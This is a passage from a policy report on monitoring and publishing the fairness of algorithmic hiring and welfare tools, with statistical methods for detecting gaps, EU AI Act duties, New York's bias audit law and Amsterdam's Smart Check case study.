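*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as a change in performance that differs between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1,739,666 operations. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its predictions for patients as a whole became less reliable.

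The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. This happened even though none of the models used race as an input. Recalibrating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

The difference in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models that the researchers did not update. Recalibration returned the difference almost to its original size for readmissions, reduced the widening for deaths and had no effect for pneumonia. A provider's statement to the council that an update has made the tool "more accurate overall" therefore does not show whether the tool is still fair.

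The gap between two groups can also shrink because results get worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed without benefiting either group. The council should look at each group's rate as well as the ratio between them.

Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they did not correct for their many comparisons. Even with 1.7 million operations, they had too few patients who were neither Black nor white to analyse them by quarter. They also had outcome data that the council lacks, because a hospital soon learns whether a patient got pneumonia. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes monitoring without such outcomes as very challenging and notes mathematical limits to what it can achieve. The council will therefore have to rely mainly on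 selection rates.

### How long it takes to see a gap

Suppose 200 people a month apply for office jobs, 120 men and 80 women, and an update brings back the original shortlisting rates of 30% for men and 21% for women. In a typical month the tool would shortlist 36 men and 17 women. The significance test used before launch gives a z of about 1.4, below the threshold of 1.96, so one month of data isn't enough to distinguish the gap from chance.

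The number of people needed in each group, if the groups are equal in size, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With rates of 30% and 21%, n is about 364. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) also covers groups of unequal size. With three men for every two women, the council would need about 445 men and 296 women, which would take nearly four months.

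Smaller gaps take much longer to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If the tool kept shortlisting 27% of men but the rate for women fell to 21.6%, the impact ratio would be 0.8. The council would need about ten months of applications to have the same chance of detecting that gap.

Acting on the ratio alone in the meantime would be a mistake. Even if the tool shortlisted 26% of both sexes in the long run, the monthly ratio for women would fall below 0.8 by chance nearly one month in five. Calculated quarterly, it would do so only about 6% of the time.

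The council can pool several months or several similar jobs, but pooling can hide a recent change. If the original gap returned for the last three months of a year, the ratio for the whole year would still be 0.88. The council should therefore look at the latest quarter and the past year side by side. It should not pool office jobs with library jobs if one type is much more competitive, for the same reason it separated them in the first test.

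Pooling won't help much with blind applicants. If four apply each month, and the tool cuts their chance of being shortlisted from 26% to 13%, the council would need roughly 55 of them, or more than a year of applications, to detect the drop. The council would do better to have someone use a screen reader to submit invented applications every few months, and to read every real application from this group.

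### False alarms

If the council tests for a gap between men and women every month at the 5% level, and there is no gap, it still has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it also tests for age, ethnicity and disability, the chance rises above 90%, assuming the results are independent. Adding each month's data to the earlier data and testing the total again lowers the risk, but the chance of a false alarm is still about 19% after ten such tests.

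A simple remedy is to test each quarter separately and require a z-score of 2.5. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% a year for each comparison, but the council would have only an even chance of detecting the original gap in any one quarter.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an organisation can check as often as it likes. They imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets that the system is unfair. In the council's case, the gambler would bet on pairs of applicants, one man and one woman, and stake a share λ of the money each time:

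money after = money before × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

A result is 1 if the tool shortlists the person and 0 if it does not. If the tool favours neither sex, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most one in 20. The council can therefore treat 20 euros as an alarm, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it watches. With the original gap and a stake of 20%, the gambler would need about 300 pairs on average to reach 20 euros, or just under four months. In the researchers' version, the stake adjusts to earlier results and the gambler can bet in either direction.

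Managers may find a chart of a running total, known as a CUSUM chart, easier to follow. Each month, the data scientist subtracts an allowance from that month's gap in percentage points and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. With an allowance of 5 points, monthly gaps of 3, 9, 8 and 10 points give totals of 0, 4, 7 and 12. An alarm set at 10 would sound in the fourth month. For the council, this chart would take about three months on average to detect the original gap, and would raise a false alarm roughly once every four or five years.

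*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, reports both the false-alarm rate and the delay for charts of this kind, and presents its method as an initial probe, not a validated tool. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and the chart may miss a problem entirely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tried such charts on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with simulated changes after launch. The charts almost immediately flagged nine models that had never met the fairness limit of 0.1. They flagged five that had met it seven or eight steps after the change began. They never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long enough. The researchers chose the size of the changes, so these results don't indicate how often real systems drift.

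*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies a single running test of whether a system works as intended for every group. This limits false alarms, but after an alarm the council would still have to find out which group was affected.

### A monitoring plan for the council

The council could write the following plan into its decision log before launch. The trigger levels are matters of judgement, and another employer might reasonably choose different ones.

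| What to check | For whom | How often | What triggers a review | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting rates | Women and men, age groups, and ethnic groups once enough people have answered | Every quarter, beside the past year | Impact ratio below 0.8 with z above 2.5, or an alarm from the running total | Data scientist |
| Interviews and job offers | The same groups | Every six months | Impact ratio for interviews more than 0.1 below the tool's own | Head of recruitment |
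| Overrides | The same groups | Every quarter | Recruiters skip one group more often, or almost never depart from the ranking | Head of recruitment |
| Complaints and appeals | Everyone | On arrival | One upheld complaint, or two about the same obstacle | Discrimination lawyer |
| Who applies | The same groups, and disabled applicants | Every quarter | A group's share of applicants changes by more than a quarter | Recruiters |
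| Updates | Every group in the original test | Before the council accepts an update | Any retraining or new feature | Data scientist |

Whoever spots a trigger should tell the head of recruitment within a week. The head of recruitment then has, say, 30 days to work out the cause with the lawyer and the provider. If they can't explain the gap or justify it by then, the council suspends the tool.

Some findings should lead to suspension on the same day, such as a paired test showing that changing a name from a man's to a woman's lowers the ranking, a model change the provider made without notice, or a blind applicant's report, confirmed by a recruiter, that the form deletes their answers. No significance test is needed to act on the applicant's report.

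Rejected applicants can't see their ranking and may not suspect a problem, so the council should not treat a low number of complaints as evidence that the tool is fair. It should tell rejected applicants how to ask for a person to reread their application, and record the outcomes for each group. If recruiters reverse 20% of women's appealed rejections and 5% of men's, the tool may be missing suitable women. People who appeal are not typical applicants, so this difference is only a clue, but it may appear months before the statistics are clear.

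The council also has to be able to suspend the tool in practice. If it has cut its recruitment staff because the tool saves time, the head of recruitment will be reluctant to switch the tool off. The council should work out in advance who would read the applications while it is off. It should also use the logs to find the people the tool ranked while the problem lasted, and have recruiters reconsider them for any job that is still open.

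### What EU law requires after launch

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

A deployer must suspend the system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The deployer does not need proof of the risk, so a council that waits for a statistically significant result (z of at least 1.96) when it already has good evidence from complaints may be breaking the law.

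Article 72 requires the provider to follow a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse information, including from deployers, about how the system performs throughout its life. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

The provider's monitoring could be more powerful than the council's, because the provider can combine results from many customers. If fifty councils of this size used the tool, it would rank about 4,000 women a month, and the provider would have enough data to detect the original gap within a few days. For ethnicity, the councils could send only group totals.

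These duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. Under the Omnibus, if a system is already on the market or in use by then, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A council that starts using such a tool in the spring of 2027 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 for more than three years. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, and a new feature such as the "career continuity score" might count as a significant change.

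#### Serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The definition of a serious incident includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", so discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider has fifteen days to report after becoming aware of the incident, or two days if the infringement is widespread, which could apply to a tool that discriminates in several countries. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself.

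The European Commission issued draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would have to report. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, companies could comment until 7 November 2025, and the Commission was then to publish a final version. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank that takes account of the Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft. It gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for systems such as hiring tools.

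The draft covers how to judge whether the AI system caused an incident and when the provider becomes aware of it. Both are difficult with indirect discrimination, because a provider could argue that it knew about a shortlisting gap but not that the council could not justify it. The council should send the provider its lawyer's conclusion as well as the figures, so that this argument is harder to make.

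#### Updating the FRIA

Once the council has a FRIA, it must keep the six items up to date. Using the tool for library jobs would change the description of the process, and using it for every vacancy would change how often it runs. A rise in applications from recent immigrants would change the groups affected, and a new gap would change the specific risks. If recruiters stopped reading low-ranked applications, the account of human oversight would be wrong. The council should go through the six items after every review, because with its monitoring figures it would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't noticed a change. Data protection law also requires the council to review its DPIA when the risk changes.

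### Ending the system by default

Even a system that never sets off an alarm may not be worth keeping. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a sunset clause, which would at least make a public body consider whether to keep such a system after about three years.

A stricter version of the review clause ends the system on a fixed date unless an evaluation supports keeping it. The people who want to keep the system then have to show that it works, whereas an ordinary review depends on somebody persuading busy managers to abandon a tool that everyone is used to. A pilot with a fixed end can serve the same purpose, and Amsterdam abandoned a system for checking welfare applications after one.

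After three years, the council would have about 7,200 applications for office jobs, enough to detect a gap of about three percentage points between men and women. It would also need to estimate how many suitable people the tool had turned down. To do this, it could give recruiters ten randomly chosen applications a month from below the shortlist, mixed in with the shortlisted ones, for a total of 360 over the three years. It should compare the results with its record of how recruiters chose before they had the tool.

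The evaluation should take place about six months before the end date, led by someone other than the provider or the head of recruitment. The council's elected members could then vote on whether to renew the tool. The contract has to end on the same date as the tool's approved period, because a council that still owes two years of licence fees will find it hard to vote against renewal.

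## What should be reported to the public or to an oversight body?

A rejected applicant, a local journalist, a university researcher and an equality body might all ask the council whether its tool discriminates. They need different information, and the council can't safely give all of it to everyone.

### Four audiences

Applicants need to know before they apply that the council uses a tool, what it does, and how to ask for an adjustment if they have a disability. If the council rejects them, they need to know how to get a person to reread their application. The EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. According to its recitals, this notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes, and the right to an explanation. An impact ratio is less useful to applicants, because it doesn't show whether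 the tool assessed them wrongly.

Journalists and voters need to make comparisons, and they can use a list of the council's systems, the results for each group, and the name of the manager who accepted the residual risk. They usually can't check the figures, but they can ask why the council didn't test for a particular problem.

Researchers can check the figures if they have individual records or can run the tool on invented applications. In 2023, Rotterdam gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED the model it had used to select welfare recipients for investigation. By running it, they found that being a woman or having children could raise a person's risk score. The AI Act gives researchers no right to such access, so access depends on the council and its contract with the provider. The council could let researchers analyse pseudonymised records on its own computers and check any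 results before they take them away. It can't share any ethnicity data it collected under the Act's exception for bias testing, so it would have to run that part of the analysis for them.

Oversight bodies can demand documents that the council or the provider would prefer to keep private. They need the decision log, the test results and the complaints, including the parts that would identify people or reveal how the tool works.

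### What the authorities receive

Deployers send the results of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the market surveillance authority on the Commission's form. The authority doesn't have to approve the results or reply, so a weak FRIA could go unread until somebody complains.

The authority has strong powers if it checks a system. Under the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system. The authority can also see the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient. It must protect any trade secrets it learns.

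Article 77 gives similar but weaker powers to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the original wording, an equality body could request documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Digital Omnibus changed this so that the equality body now sends its request to the authority, which must provide the documents "without undue delay". If the authority doesn't have them, it must get them from the provider or deployer.

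This adds a step with no fixed deadline, and an equality body investigating the council would have to wait for another authority that may be short of staff. But the new wording covers "any information or documentation" under the Act, while the old wording covered only documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to the council.

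If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. The authority must carry it out within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The authority must also tell equality bodies when someone reports a serious incident involving fundamental rights.

How well this works will depend partly on national governments. Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) commented on draft guidance about these powers before the EU settled the final text. Its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* welcomed some of the clarifications but warned that several sections risked "unduly narrowing" the powers in practice.

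### What the public will see in the EU database

The AI Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. The provider of the council's tool must enter its name, the tool's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the instructions for use. The council must then register its own use of the tool and add summaries of its FRIA findings and its DPIA. The council may not use the tool if the provider hasn't registered it.

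The public will not see the completed FRIA form, the provider's technical documentation or the data behind the tests. The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a council might write only that it found "a medium risk to equality" and took measures. Journalists could ask for the full assessment under freedom of information law, but the council may be able to withhold parts of it.

Only public authorities and those acting on their behalf have to register as deployers, so the database will include a summary of a council's assessment of its hiring tool but not of a bank's assessment of its credit-scoring system. The bank must send its results to the oversight authority but doesn't have to publish them. Law enforcement, migration and border control systems are registered in a restricted section, where authorities don't have to include a summary of the FRIA. Russo Botero and Scott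 want more effective transparency mechanisms for these assessments, and the gaps in the database support their case.

A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed category such as hiring. The provider must still register the system and state which exemption it relies on, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to summarise its reasons. The public will see that a provider has exempted itself, but will have to ask an authority to find out why. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amending law as a whole "weakens the AI Act". The criticism seems fair on this point, since providers must document their reasons anyway and could summarise them with little effort.

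It is unclear when registration starts. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, but the registration duty is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* reports that registration appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027. Providers have an argument for waiting, because the rules defining a high-risk system are in Section 1 and don't apply until 2 December 2027. If the council launches its tool before then, it might not have to publish anything in the database until August 2030.

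### Public registers elsewhere

Several governments already publish lists of their algorithms. The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, and by 2025 it had about a thousand entries. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the register. Some were experiments or minor office tools, and registration was not yet legally required. Still, readers could not assume the government wasn't using a system because it was missing from the register.

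The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies explain what a tool does, what data it uses and who oversees it. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The requirement doesn't cover local councils, though they can publish records voluntarily.

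Canadian departments publish the most detail, because their published assessments include their answers to the questionnaire. In spring 2024 they had published fewer than 20 assessments, while researchers at Western University had identified about 300 uses of AI across the federal government. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the duty to publish covers only systems that help to make administrative decisions. In November 2025 the government added a broader register with more than 400 systems, though its entries are much shorter than the assessments.

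New York City publishes a yearly list of the AI tools its agencies use. The March 2026 edition contained a record number, but Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools. The increase may therefore mean that agencies use more AI or that they have become better at reporting it.

All these registers rely on organisations to report the systems they use. The Dutch auditors found the missing systems by asking organisations directly, and this could be repeated regularly. An official could also compare a register with public contracts and invoices. This would catch most purchases, but it would have missed the software that Palantir gave to the New Orleans police for free.

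### New York's experiment with compulsory publication

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of making private employers publish the results of bias audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion has needed an independent bias audit from the past year. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool, and post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability, and it doesn't stop employers from using a tool with low impact ratios.

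The auditor has a lot of freedom in how to run the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as particular years, if the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the problems they met. They run a company that sells auditing software, so they have experience of audits but also an interest in making them stricter.

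Few employers have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for them. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that 96% of published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths benchmark.

That figure doesn't show that hiring tools in New York are fair, because employers with bad results have more reason not to publish them. Suppose 200 employers use such tools, and half have ratios above 0.8. If 20 of those 100 publish their audits, but only one of the others does, 20 of the 21 published audits (95%) will show a good result.

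Even a complete and honest audit can miss disparities if it gives only overall rates. *Applied and Filtered* examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired. An audit of these totals would find no significant difference. But breaking the results down by stage and type of job revealed impact ratios of 0.76 for reaching the shortlist for full-time jobs and 0.79 for mid-salary jobs. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis of 116 public audits under the New York law, which called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". The council should therefore publish its results for each type of job where the numbers are large enough.

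#### What silence means

An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to the tool it uses. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, to mean that the tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or override a human conclusion. An employer with a tool like the council's could argue that its recruiters make up their own minds, even if they rarely read past the top of the ranking.

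*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered". Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because not finding an audit did not prove that an employer had broken the law. If candidates or the city agency that enforces the law find no audit, they cannot conclude that the employer broke the law either.

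The New York State Comptroller audited that agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in December 2025. The audit called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. It adds that applicants often don't know a tool is screening them, so a system based on complaints is unlikely to work.

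The law remains in force in 2026. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper warns employers to expect stricter enforcement. More inspections should catch employers that ignore the law, but they won't help much with those that can plausibly argue that it doesn't cover them.

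Lawmakers could solve this by requiring every employer above a certain size to post a statement that it uses no such tool, that it uses one and has attached the audit, or that it uses one but considers the tool exempt, and why. Failing to post a statement would itself be a violation, and inspectors could start with the weakest claims to exemption. The EU does half of this by requiring providers to register systems that they have exempted. This would work better if providers still had to give their reasons.

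### Objections to publication

Providers object that publication would reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold source code or the exact weight of each feature, but a competitor can learn almost nothing about how the tool works from knowing that it shortlists 27% of men and 25.5% of women. The council can publish these results and let the authorities see the rest in confidence. A contract that lets the council show test results to authorities may not let it publish them, so it should ask for permission to publish too.

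Disclosure could also help people game the system. If the council announced that the tool gives extra points for the phrase "customer service", applicants would add it to their forms, and those with a careers adviser or a good chatbot would probably do so first. The council can avoid this by describing the kinds of information the tool considers without giving the weights. If a criterion is necessary for the job, such as a driving licence, disclosing it helps applicants decide whether to apply.

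The risk of gaming is greater in fraud detection, where people could use a list of warning signs to avoid a check. Even there, the risk doesn't justify secrecy about every factor. The Dutch tax authorities could have disclosed that their model used citizenship without helping anyone to cheat, because parents can't change their citizenship to avoid a check.

Privacy is a more serious problem for small groups. Suppose the council reports that it shortlisted 4 of 15 applicants from one ethnic group across all jobs, and 3 of 14 for office jobs. Anyone can subtract and learn that the group's only applicant for another job reached the shortlist. In a small town, colleagues may know who that applicant is. The council could withhold figures for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, and check that nobody can work them out from other tables. New York's rules similarly let auditors leave out impact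 ratios for categories that make up less than 2% of the data. But the council often knows least about the groups it leaves out. It should name these groups, explain that it has too little data on them, and give the authority their figures in confidence.

Finally, assessors may write more cautiously if they expect their words to be published. A recruiter might not record an objection to the tool, or the team might replace "we have no evidence for this criterion" with something vaguer. Publishing a summary and filing the full assessment confidentially reduces this pressure, but it lets the council leave out the worst findings. The market surveillance authority could discourage that by comparing a sample of published summaries with the full assessments. The council should also copy its test results and its list of untested groups into the summary unchanged, since it would be most tempted to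 soften these.

Each of these objections applies to particular details, which the council can usually withhold while still publishing its results, so none of them is a good reason to publish nothing.

### What the council should publish

Before it launches the tool, the council could publish the following entry on its website and link to it from every job advertisement:

| | Tool for ranking job applications |
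|---|---|
| **What it does** | Ranks applications for office jobs. Recruiters choose whom to interview. |
| **What it considers** | Qualifications, skills and work experience. It does not use gaps in employment. |
| **Test results** | On 2,000 past applications, the tool shortlisted 27% of men and 25.5% of women. We rejected an earlier version, which shortlisted 30% of men and 21% of women, mainly because it ranked people lower for career gaps. |
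| **What we don't know** | We had too few applications to test whether the tool treats ethnic minorities or blind applicants fairly. |
| **Who accepted the risk** | The director of corporate services, on 9 March 2027, for office jobs only. |
| **If we reject you** | You can ask for a person to reread your application. You can also complain to us or to the equality body. |
| **Next review** | One year after we start using the tool. Our approval ends after three years unless councillors renew it. |

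The provider may object to the sentence about the earlier version, especially if it still sells that version. The council should include the sentence anyway if the contract allows, because it would be the most useful part of the entry for another council considering the same product.

Once a year, the council should add the shortlisting and interview rates for each group that is large enough, along with the number of applicants, so that readers can tell a real gap from a chance result. It should also report how many complaints it upheld, whether it suspended the tool, and which version it now uses. The council should keep old entries online so that people can see changes.

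The council can send the full FRIA and the decision log to the market surveillance authority, even if it launches the tool before it is required to send them. It should ask its lawyers to remove personal details from both documents, and it should then publish as much of them as it can. Wherever it withholds something, it should say what is missing and why, and name the authority that can see it.

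## Do these assessments prevent discrimination in practice?

The most direct evidence that these assessments prevent discrimination would be projects that organisations changed or stopped because of them. Smaller gaps between groups and fewer upheld complaints would also count. But an organisation can change a system without making it fairer, and complaints may be few only because applicants don't know about the tool. Smaller gaps in real decisions are probably the best evidence, provided that they don't come from worse results for one group.

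Assessed projects are hard to compare with unassessed ones, because governments tend to require assessments for the riskiest systems. Suppose 40% of risky systems and 5% of other systems would discriminate without an assessment, and an assessment halves the chance. If a government assesses only the risky systems, 20% of the assessed systems will discriminate, compared with 5% of the rest. Assessments would then appear to make discrimination four times as likely, although they halved it for the risky systems. Where assessments are voluntary, the comparison probably makes them look more effective than they are, since organisations that choose to do them may be more careful in general. Organisations that skip the assessment also rarely measure gaps between groups, and a project that never launches has no results to compare.

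*Applied and Filtered* points out that independent evaluations of AI systems in use at public employment and welfare services are also fairly rare. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, and one of the best documented is a welfare project in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, an algorithm that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with real problems, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

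Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score.

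The city assessed Smart Check thoroughly. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, lists separate impact assessments for data protection, human rights and AI. An employee was to check every flagged application before anyone investigated it. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

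Smart Check's training data had weaknesses that these reviews did not remove. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. The city admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively. Like the council's hiring tool, Smart Check learned from past decisions that might have been biased.

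### The bias the city found and corrected

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The first model treated people with and without Dutch citizenship very differently:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants ("false positive share") | 13.7% | 17.7% |
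| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate ("false positive rate") | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged ("false discovery rate") | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the false positive share as its measure of fairness, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants.

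The city's measure was sensible, but it counted false positives as a share of everyone in a group. An applicant with nothing to investigate would probably care more about their own chance of being flagged. Judging by the figures in the table, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, those Dutch applicants would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (0.15 / 0.53), and those non-Dutch applicants a 37% chance (0.15 / 0.40).

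The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they launch a system. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model. In a common version of this technique, some cases count more than others, so that the model learns from data in which background and problems are unrelated. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. The developer counts each Western problem case as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, so that both groups have 50. For applicants without problems, the weights are reversed.

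Reweighting almost closed the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. It did not help men, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse after reweighting. The city corrected the model only for nationality. In internal tests, the corrected model seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

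### What welfare recipients advised

The city had also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents. City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the committee advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site with the city's own account of the project, the committee thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city would process too much personal data to catch a few irregularities, and that the public had too little control over such algorithms. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the committee's letter.

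The committee influenced the design of Smart Check but not the decision to build it. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the committee would ever have approved the project, and he may have been right. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition. If people object to using AI at all, removing variables does not address their objection.

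Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, a reversal of the bias in the first model. The journalists found that it was more likely to wrongly flag parents too, a bias the city had not checked for. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

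openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. According to the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. On performance, the two accounts contradict each other. On bias they are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications may be too few for a clear answer. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the significance test used for the council's tool would give a z of about 1.4, which chance could explain. With 20% and 24.4%, z would be about 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96.

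The design of the pilot may have made the results harder to interpret. Lighthouse Reports says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, although the journalists' joint article describes a person reviewing the same applications. In the city's earlier analysis, caseworkers had been biased against women and Dutch nationals. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have treated these groups better than Smart Check did in the same months.

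The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most people needed investigating, so the score at which it flagged someone was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised that score. The journalists found it harder to explain why the bias had changed direction.

De Koning and others wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. City councillors agreed in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

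### Did the assessment work?

There is a good case that Amsterdam's assessment worked, if the purpose of an assessment is to stop a system that may discriminate. The city looked for bias, found it twice, and gave up the system after a few months, whereas the Dutch tax authorities used their model for years.

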